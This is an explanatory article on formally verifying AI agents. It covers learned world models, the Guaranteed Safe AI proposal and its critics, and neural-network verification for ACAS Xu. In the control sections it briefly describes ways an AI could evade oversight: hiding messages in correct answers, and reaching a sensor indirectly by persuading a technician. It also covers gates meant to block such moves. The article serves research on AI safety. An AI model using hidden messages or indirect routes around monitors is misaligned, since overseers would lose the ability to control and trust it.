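# Formal verification of learned world models and utility functions

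## What would have to be specified and verified

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system has a stated property. It works well on hand-designed systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel proved to match its formal specification. This proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

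Artificial agents are a harder case. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some objective, such as a program that steers a robot. In the textbook picture, it chooses using a world model, which predicts what its actions will cause, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If people could write both down formally and prove them correct, they would have good grounds to trust an agent before letting it act. But many modern agents are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights automatically until the network performs well, so no one writes them by hand or labels what they represent.

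### Proof and testing

This small program computes the absolute value of a whole number *x*:

```
if x < 0:      y = -x
otherwise:     y = x
must hold:     y >= 0
```

The last line is a specification, a formal statement of what the program should achieve. Running the program on −7 and getting 7 shows that it works for −7. A proof has two cases. If *x* is negative, *y* equals −*x*, which is positive. If *x* is zero or more, *y* equals *x*, so it is also zero or more. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs.

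The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself discussed an exception, where the set of inputs is finite and one can try them all. For example, a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit number.

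*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the general verification task as *E, M ⊨ P*, meaning that the system *M*, working in the environment *E*, satisfies the property *P*. A verifier is a procedure that takes these three inputs and tries to determine whether the claim holds. If it does not, the verifier typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*).

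A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Useful tools can be sound without being complete, as with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When Dafny checks code that calls a routine, it uses only the routine's specification, not its code. So with the specification above, Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, even though the program returns 3.

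Some verifiers also produce a certificate, a mathematical object that, if valid, proves the property and is easier to check than to find. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, applies the idea to ordinary programs, which would return a checkable proof with each answer. The user then has to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the program that produced the proof.

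### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a loading dock to a packing station. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses a similar setting. The robot can take the main corridor, where it sometimes has to wait behind a worker, or a shortcut across a lane that forklifts use.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it by these parts:

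- a finite set *S* of states, one of them the starting state;
- a finite set *A* of actions;
- a transition function *δ*, which takes a state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state;
- labels on the states, such as "goal" or "hazard", so that a specification can refer to them.

The next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and not on how the robot got there. For the warehouse, four states will do: dock, corridor, station and collision. From the dock, the robot can enter the corridor, which always succeeds. Each attempt to move on from the corridor reaches the station with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot waiting. Or it can take the shortcut, which ends at the station with probability 0.95 and in a collision with probability 0.05. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

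A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. A reward function scores each step, and a reinforcement-learning agent is trained to maximise the total. Say the robot gets 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per move, with a failed attempt counting as a move. The corridor takes 1 + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.11 moves on average, so its expected total is about 7.89. The shortcut's expected total is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. A robot that knows the odds and maximises this reward perfectly therefore takes the shortcut and hits a forklift on one trip in twenty.

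The warehouse owner may rank the outcomes differently. If a safe delivery has utility 1 and a collision has utility −100, the corridor has an expected utility of 1 and the shortcut has 0.95 − 5 = −4.05. The reward function was a poor approximation of the owner's utility function, and more training on it would not help.

A safety specification is less ambitious than a utility function, since it only separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. In the notation of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, one could write P≥0.99 [¬collision U station], which means that the robot reaches the station without colliding first, with probability at least 0.99. The corridor policy satisfies this specification, but the shortcut does not. Under the corridor policy the probability is 1, because the chance of waiting behind workers forever is zero.

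In the example, the list "dock, corridor, station" can serve as a certificate that the corridor policy never leads to a collision. A checker confirms that the list contains the starting state and omits the collision state, and that no move under the policy leads off the list. Finding such a list can be hard in a large model, but checking it takes one pass through the transitions.

### Two things called a world model

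An agent's world model is whatever inside the agent predicts the consequences of its actions, either as a separate component or implicitly in its weights. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting.

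People who prove things about agents often use "world model" to mean something else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier into one framework. Its world model is the mathematical description of the environment that a proof takes as given, the *E* in Wing's formula. The four-state warehouse above could be the verifier's world model while the robot itself plans with a neural network trained on camera footage. Both models can be wrong about the actual warehouse.

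*DeepFleet* (2025) presents four neural-network designs of this general kind, trained on millions of robot-hours of data from Amazon's warehouses to predict how robot fleets move. Such a network would be an agent's world model if a robot's planner used it, and a verifier's world model if an engineer assumed its predictions in a safety proof.

An agent and its verifier can also share one model. Delgrange proposes agents that learn a model as they act, with a verifier checking their policy against that same model, so people don't have to build a second one by hand. But I think a single error in the model can then undermine both the agent's behavior and the proof.

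A learned world model need not be a neural network. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays interactive puzzle games using a Python program as its world model. The agent writes the program, runs it to plan, and after each change tests whether it still reproduces all past observations. People can read the program, which is an advantage over weights, but its agreement with past observations does not prove that it is correct in situations the agent has yet to meet. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) also uses programs instead of weights, and covers only domains whose rules someone can specify.

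### Four questions

The statement "we have verified the robot" could be an answer to any of these:

1. Is the specification what people want?
2. Is the verifier's world model true?
3. Does the agent meet the specification in that model?
4. Does the agent actually use the world model and utility function that someone checked?

A proof of *E, M ⊨ P* shows only that the agent meets the specification in the model. Experience with ordinary software suggests that faults usually lie outside what was proved. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, where the developers had made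 false assumptions about the environment. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent case that fits the pattern. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. Another AI agent then attacked the library with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find two bugs, one in a file parser that nobody had verified and one in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

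**What people want.** If the specification for an absolute value function requires only that the output *y* be at least 0, a program that returns 0 for every input *x* satisfies it, as the guide to Dafny demonstrates. This is easy to fix by also requiring that *y* equal *x* or −*x*, because absolute value has an exact mathematical definition. Nobody has an exact definition of good conduct in a warehouse, and the specification given earlier permits the robot to crush the parcel or park in front of a fire exit. Even for conventional systems, according to *Sciduction* (2012), specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent.

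Learning makes this worse, because a robot with a camera receives pixels, and no one can write a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a worker. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is simple to state and does not mention pixels, but it refers to the actual positions of objects, so the proof needs a model of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without such a model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not what effects the outputs have. A word like "harm" is even harder to specify, since people disagree about its edge cases.

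A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof assumes a false model of the machine. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that a textbook method for searching a sorted list, which its author had proved correct and tested, contained a bug for two decades. The method adds two positions in the list and halves the sum. In a list of a billion or more entries, the sum can exceed the largest number a standard machine integer can hold and wrap round to a negative value. The proof had assumed ordinary arithmetic. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) classes this as proving the wrong property but grants that it could equally be called a false assumption, so the line between the two problems is not always sharp.

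Suppose the robot's engineers learn the transition probabilities from data gathered when the forklifts were mostly idle, and the shortcut's collision risk is 0.001 in the learned model instead of 0.05. The shortcut then delivers safely with probability 0.999 in that model, so every possible policy meets the 0.99 specification. A sound verifier will prove this, even though the real robot still collides on one shortcut trip in twenty.

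High predictive accuracy would not have exposed the error. If one recorded trip in a thousand used the shortcut, a model could be wrong about all of those and still be right about 99.9% of trips. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that safety cannot be inferred from accuracy alone. Zou (2026) adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a safety claim often depends on assumptions and operating limits that are not part of the learned model. Small errors also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

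A cautious engineer can let the model include more behaviour than is possible, such as workers stepping anywhere at any moment. Proofs against such a model are safer to rely on, but Seshia and colleagues warn that in settings like city traffic it would produce too many spurious failures to be useful. Wing points out that a statistical description of the unseen data may rest on the same assumptions used to build the learned system, which would make the reasoning circular.

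**Whether the agent meets the specification.** With four states, checking this takes only arithmetic. Much larger hand-written models can also be checked if they are regular enough. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10¹⁰ states. But a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, so trying every input is infeasible.

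Proof by cases is also harder for neural networks. The absolute-value program has one branch, so it needs two cases. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 1,000 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Specialised verification algorithms rule out most of these without checking them individually, but there is no design document to guide the search. If the robot keeps learning after the proof, its weights change and the proof no longer applies to it.

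**Whether the agent uses what was checked.** Older agent designs kept the predictive model, the utility function and the policy in separate modules. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* regards this as favourable to verification, since guarantees about the parts can combine into a guarantee about the whole. An engineer can read the planner's code to see which utility function it calls, but a single network trained to turn camera images into motor commands has no such code. Suppose a robot is trained to deliver parcels to a packing station that has a green lamp above it throughout training. The robot may have learned to deliver parcels to the station or to go to green lamps, and its behaviour in training would be consistent with either. Dalrymple and colleagues list the possibility that a system fails to internalise even a correctly specified goal among the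 basic problems of AI safety.

It can also be unclear whether a system uses the world model that was verified. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. It had apparently learned a patchwork of local rules and no coherent street map, so verifying a map of Manhattan would not have verified what the model used to give directions.

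How much the robot's inner workings matter depends on the kind of proof. If a verifier shows directly that the robot's policy meets the specification, the inner workings can stay obscure, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as an advantage of their approach. If the proof instead relies on a verified utility function and a verified world model to show that the robot will behave well, it fails unless the robot uses them to choose its actions.

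## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that judge an agent by what it would do in a mathematical model of its environment, without examining its inner workings. The 17 authors include deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the verification researchers Seshia and Wing. Their argument starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

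### The formal definition

The definition starts with a set *A* of actions, a set *S* of world states and a set *O* of observations, which are what the agent perceives. It has four parts:

- A policy *π* chooses an action for every history of past observations and actions. *Π* is the set of all policies.
- A world model *m*: *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. (Δ means "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 means "sets of".) *M* is the set of all world models.
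- A safety specification *ψ*: *Π* × *M* → [0, 1] gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 in each world model.
- A verifier *V*: *Π* × *M* → 𝒫([0, 1]) computes or estimates this score and returns a set of values, such as an interval.

A system qualifies if *V*(*π*, *m*) lies within a permissible range, which people must choose. In the warehouse example, *ψ* could be the probability that the robot reaches the station without a collision, which is 1 for the corridor and 0.95 for the shortcut. If the permissible range is 0.99 to 1, a verifier that returns [0.93, 0.97] for the shortcut correctly rejects it. A cruder verifier might return [0.9, 1] for the corridor and reject it too, even though the corridor is safe.

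The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also includes two requirements that its formal notation omits. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification.

A utility function can serve as the specification if it has an upper and a lower bound. The proposal calls for specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that an agent gains nothing by optimizing further.

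### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against models that scientists wrote | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
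| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | Logical formula in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and humans audited | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
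| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Same, with the search aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

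*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees, but its definition also admits "asymptotic" guarantees, which become reliable only as computing time grows without limit. With some kinds of world model or specification, an approach may or may not qualify, depending on its details. A system cannot qualify if it has no specification or if its assumptions about the world are only implicit in its training data.

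This ranking puts a neural network that predicts its environment, like Amazon's DeepFleet models, at level 1 however accurate it is, because the network is a black-box simulator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests two ways to learn a world model that ranks higher. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices, for experts to audit. Or a neural network could learn to sample from *P*(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* of the environment given the data *D*. A verifier could then check a policy against many plausible theories instead of only the best one. Computing *P*(*T* | *D*) exactly is usually infeasible, so the second approach relies on approximations that improve with more computation.

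### Unpredictable people and opaque agents

Nobody can write a model of warehouse workers that is both readable and highly accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead use a nondeterministic model, which lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities. This is one reason *m* returns a set of distributions rather than one. The verifier has to prove that the specification holds under every distribution in the set.

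Suppose the model gives only a range, from 0.5 to 1, for the probability that each attempt to leave the corridor succeeds. The robot still reaches the station with probability 1, whatever the workers do within that range. But if the model lets workers block the corridor forever, then in the worst case the robot never arrives, and the proof of delivery fails. An engineer could still prove that the robot never collides on this route.

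Nondeterminism can also represent the agent itself. Suppose an opaque neural network proposes each action, a gate blocks any action it cannot prove acceptable, and a simple backup controller takes over when an action is blocked. A proof about this arrangement can let the network propose any action, so nobody has to understand its weights, but the gate, the backup controller and the world model still have to be correct.

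*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, describes a design of this kind called the black-box simplex architecture. Its gate checks a couple of steps ahead that the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. This is much easier to prove than that the network's plan is safe indefinitely.

A gate can only catch effects that appear in its model. An AI could, for example, hide a message to its human readers in an otherwise correct answer. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. However, few economically valuable tasks have a single correct answer. Ammann also mentions a looser version that only limits how much information the choice of answer can carry.

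### How far an imperfect model can be trusted

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − *ε*)ⁿ for a slightly wrong model. If the model has been right so far, it stays right for one more step with probability at least 1 − *ε*. Multiplying over *n* steps gives a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ that it is right for all of them. As long as the model is right, whatever the verifier proved is true in reality.

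For *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, as before, the bound is about 0.37. Raising it to 0.99 would require cutting the run to 10 steps or reducing the error rate to about 1 in 100,000. The actual probability that the property holds may be higher than the bound, because many modelling errors do no harm. If the property is only proved to hold with some probability in the model, the risk that it fails there adds to the risk from modelling errors. For example, a property proved to hold with probability 0.99 in the model, over 10 steps with *ε* = 0.001, holds in reality with probability of at least about 0.98.

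The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal suggests verifying an agent for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Splitting 1,000 steps into 100 runs of 10 does not help by itself. If each run has a 0.99 chance of going right, the chance that all 100 do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as for a single run of 1,000 steps. The split helps if someone uses the breaks to compare the model's predictions with what happened. The proposal also recommends a monitor that makes this comparison continuously and hands control to a backup system when the predictions fail.

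The harder problem is that the bound provides no way to find *ε*. An error rate measured on past data may not hold for a new agent, which might seek out situations where data are scarce, like the forklift shortcut. Errors can also come from sources other than predictions. Yu divides the life of a world model into six stages, from collecting data to updating the model after deployment, and finds that errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions. A realistic *ε* would have to include all such errors that the proof assumes are absent.

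### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims

Much of the criticism targets *Provably safe systems* (2023), an earlier and bolder paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, two of the proposal's 17 authors. They call mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and they expect this path to become technically feasible soon.

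Their plan covers hardware and institutions as well as software. Programs would come with machine-checkable proofs that they meet their specifications, an older idea called proof-carrying code. Chips would run only programs with such proofs. Drones, laboratories and factories would contain secure hardware that checks each action against formal rules, and further rules would govern how people could change those rules. AI could write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker, which can be tiny. One existing checker for general mathematics is 300 lines of Python.

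Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would learn useful algorithms during training, and other AI tools would then translate these into ordinary code, partly through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The agent's learned world model would thus become readable code before anyone relied on it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this route but do not require it.

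Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that there is no alternative to provable safety on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. The inference is sound for a fully described finite machine, because one could in principle check every state. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. The proof might be too long to find or store, so a system without a known proof can still be safe. The theorem also applies only to the description of a machine, and the physical machine may differ from it. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro makes the weaker claim that complex systems without a safety proof are very likely to be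 unsafe. This is more plausible, but it rests on experience with buggy software rather than on Gödel's theorem.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the paper, Tegmark (2023) asks for harm to be impossible "according to the laws of physics". The clearest progress since then has been in software. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Tegmark reported that AI systems that write code together with a proof that it is correct succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Success at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

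### Proofs about symbols

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) responds to both proposals by arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software verification would leave the other 80% in place.

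Dickson also accuses advocates of promising failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes Guaranteed Safe AI, whose specifications can refer to probabilities of harm. That is correct for Dalrymple and colleagues, though Tegmark and Omohundro do write about making violations physically impossible. But allowing probabilities does not answer the main objection, because a proof that the risk is below 1% depends on its model as much as a proof that the risk is zero.

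In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes the related argument that the three-part framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular software-testing tool, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

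Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, because a regulator can challenge the statement that forklifts cross the lane at most once an hour far more easily than an assumption buried in training data. But making an assumption explicit is not evidence that it is true. The framework identifies what people need to know about *ε* in the bound, but they still have to find it out.

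The authors also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This seems too quick to me, because the AI's accurate model might exist only in its weights, in a form no verifier can use. A gate also has to be right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees but points out that Guaranteed Safe AI does not involve proofs about such weights. The objection therefore applies to plans to verify a large agent directly, but not to a gate that checks its outputs.

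### Threats too complex to model

Dickson's other main objections concern scale and data. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the starting state, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For chatbots, it is unclear what to simulate, because a misleading answer could reach anyone.

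Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and it may need only a rough range for the starting conditions. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was hard to model, so the engineers simulated three extra springs instead, and the robot won matches against human players. Ammann notes that this simplification had no certified error bound. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on, but not that its accuracy can be guaranteed.

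In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous models of this sort are feasible. A vacuous model allows so many possibilities that the verifier can approve almost nothing. Neither disputes that nondeterminism can make a model sound, but they disagree about whether the verifier would still approve enough useful actions.

Ammann limits the proposal to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on the choices of individual people. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. The criticism has some merit, since Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include household robots and an AI that stabilises the climate, neither of which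 fits easily within Ammann's limits.

A better defence is that narrow specifications may need only narrow models. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so a world model can be far simpler than the agent it is used to check. One could even learn the rules by training a network to predict what each move does. One could then estimate the network's error rate and prove, relative to this network, that a chess program cannot lose within *n* moves. The proof would cover games that no human tester had thought of, but the guarantee could still fail in real games if the program tended to reach positions that the network gets wrong.

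Defenders make the same argument about proving that an AI will never tamper with a particular sensor, which they say should not require a model of everything. The counterargument is that an AI might reach the sensor by many indirect routes, such as persuading a technician, in which case predicting one variable requires predicting many others. How well engineers can block these routes probably varies by case.

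This disagreement goes back to Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, which a British research agency later funded in revised form. In that plan, AI systems approaching human level would help experts build a highly detailed simulation of the world from the scientific literature, and a verifier would check policies against it. Dalrymple expected this to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Critics doubted that it could prove even a robot factory safe. They also asked how the simulation would account for undiscovered software flaws. It could hardly list them all, so either every computer involved would need verification or the simulation would have to treat anything unfamiliar as a possible attack.

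Both sides expect AI to help. Dickson accepts that it will get better at finding proofs, but sees less evidence that it will produce good models of biology or society before the dangers arrive. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to draft models and search for gaps in specifications while human experts review the results. Tegmark's figures concern proofs about code, so they don't settle whether AI can produce good models of biology or society in time.

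### The case of DNA synthesis

Both sides of the debate discuss DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order. There are several quite different proposals, and the objections apply more strongly to some than to others.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that any biochemical designs AI produces should be provably safe for humans. Taken literally, this requires proving what any given sequence would do to a human body. All of Dickson's objections apply to such a proof, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

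Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. Its world model would relate molecular structure to disease. Allowing a small risk makes the task slightly easier, but the model would still have to cover all the ways a sequence could cause harm. With present knowledge, an AI using a sound model would probably reject nearly every sequence.

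Ammann suggests checking only whether a virus can enter human cells. A verifier would model how each protein that the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair lets it in, the virus cannot infect anyone. This check would avoid the whole-body simulation that Dickson claims is necessary, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too. Ammann admits that even this check is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only viral entry, so it would miss Dickson's example of DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

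The most modest proposals use lists. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds, says the proposal in the 2023 paper was meant to use a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, with machines that refuse everything else. The proof would then be about the machine, so the complexity of the body and the lack of data about it would not matter. Hatfield-Dodds is still right that the problem has moved, but it has moved to a board of biologists, who can judge individual sequences without a formal model of human health.

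Dickson's doubts about the physical world still partly apply, because a buyer cannot easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication to check this, but concedes that it requires tamper-resistant hardware. A list of banned pathogens would also miss new ones, while a list of permitted sequences would hold up research until the board approved each addition. Unless the specification covers combinations, a customer could still order several permitted fragments and join them into something harmful.

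## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: how a neural network is verified

One of the most popular test cases for neural-network verification is a set of 45 networks that advise a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. They are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network is tiny by current standards, so a reader can follow a proof about it step by step.

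### What the networks compute

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Its designers modeled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to earlier decisions, to score every advisory in every situation. The scores balance the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and lower scores are better. The designers had an explicit world model and preferences, but the table contains only the scores that result from combining them.

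The ACAS Xu lookup table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that 45 neural networks trained to imitate the table need less than 3 megabytes. In simulations the networks performed as well as the table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead proposes storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no tests.

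Each network has five inputs:

- *ρ*, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet;
- *θ*, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians;
- *ψ*, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians;
- *v*_own and *v*_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second.

Two more quantities, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine values), determine which network to use. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

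Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that such networks should have. One of them is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, whenever

1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980 and *v*_int ≥ 960,

the score for "clear of conflict" must be higher than at least one of the other four scores. The inputs can take any value in these ranges, so a proof has to deal with whole regions at once.

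### Intervals, lines and cases

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, including a constant, and applies the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), short for "rectified linear unit". If the sum is positive, it passes through unchanged and the unit is active. If the sum is negative, the output is 0 and the unit is inactive. If every unit's state were fixed, the network would reduce to a set of linear formulas, which are easy to check, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states.

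A network with two units is enough to show how verifiers deal with this:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

It computes the absolute value of *x*. Suppose the task is to prove that *y* ≤ 1 whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the range of possible values through the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*. Each unit's output then lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. The bound *y* ≤ 2 is correct but too weak. It allows for both units to output 1 at the same time, although the first does so only at *x* = 1 and the second only at *x* = −1. In deeper networks, this effect makes the bounds looser from layer to layer.

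Linear relaxation keeps track of *x* by enclosing each unit between straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line from the point (−1, 0) to the point (1, 1), so ReLU(*z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.

The *x* terms cancel, and the property is proved. For a unit whose input *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

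Splitting on the sign of *x* also proves the property. If *x* ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x* ≤ 1. If *x* ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = −*x* ≤ 1. The split is unnecessary here, but straight-line bounds alone are often too loose. For example, *y* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5 on the same range, but the best straight-line bounds give an upper bound of 0.75. Splitting on the sign of *x* lowers that bound to 0.5.

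Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input region. If these are too weak, it splits the problem, either by treating one unit's active and inactive states as separate cases or by dividing an input's range in two, and then bounds each part. It discards a part once the bounds prove the property there, and it stops if it finds a counterexample. Tight bounds let the verifier discard parts early and show which units cannot change state within a part and so need no split. Splitting input ranges is practical for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs, rather than the thousands in a camera image.

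### Reluplex and its successors

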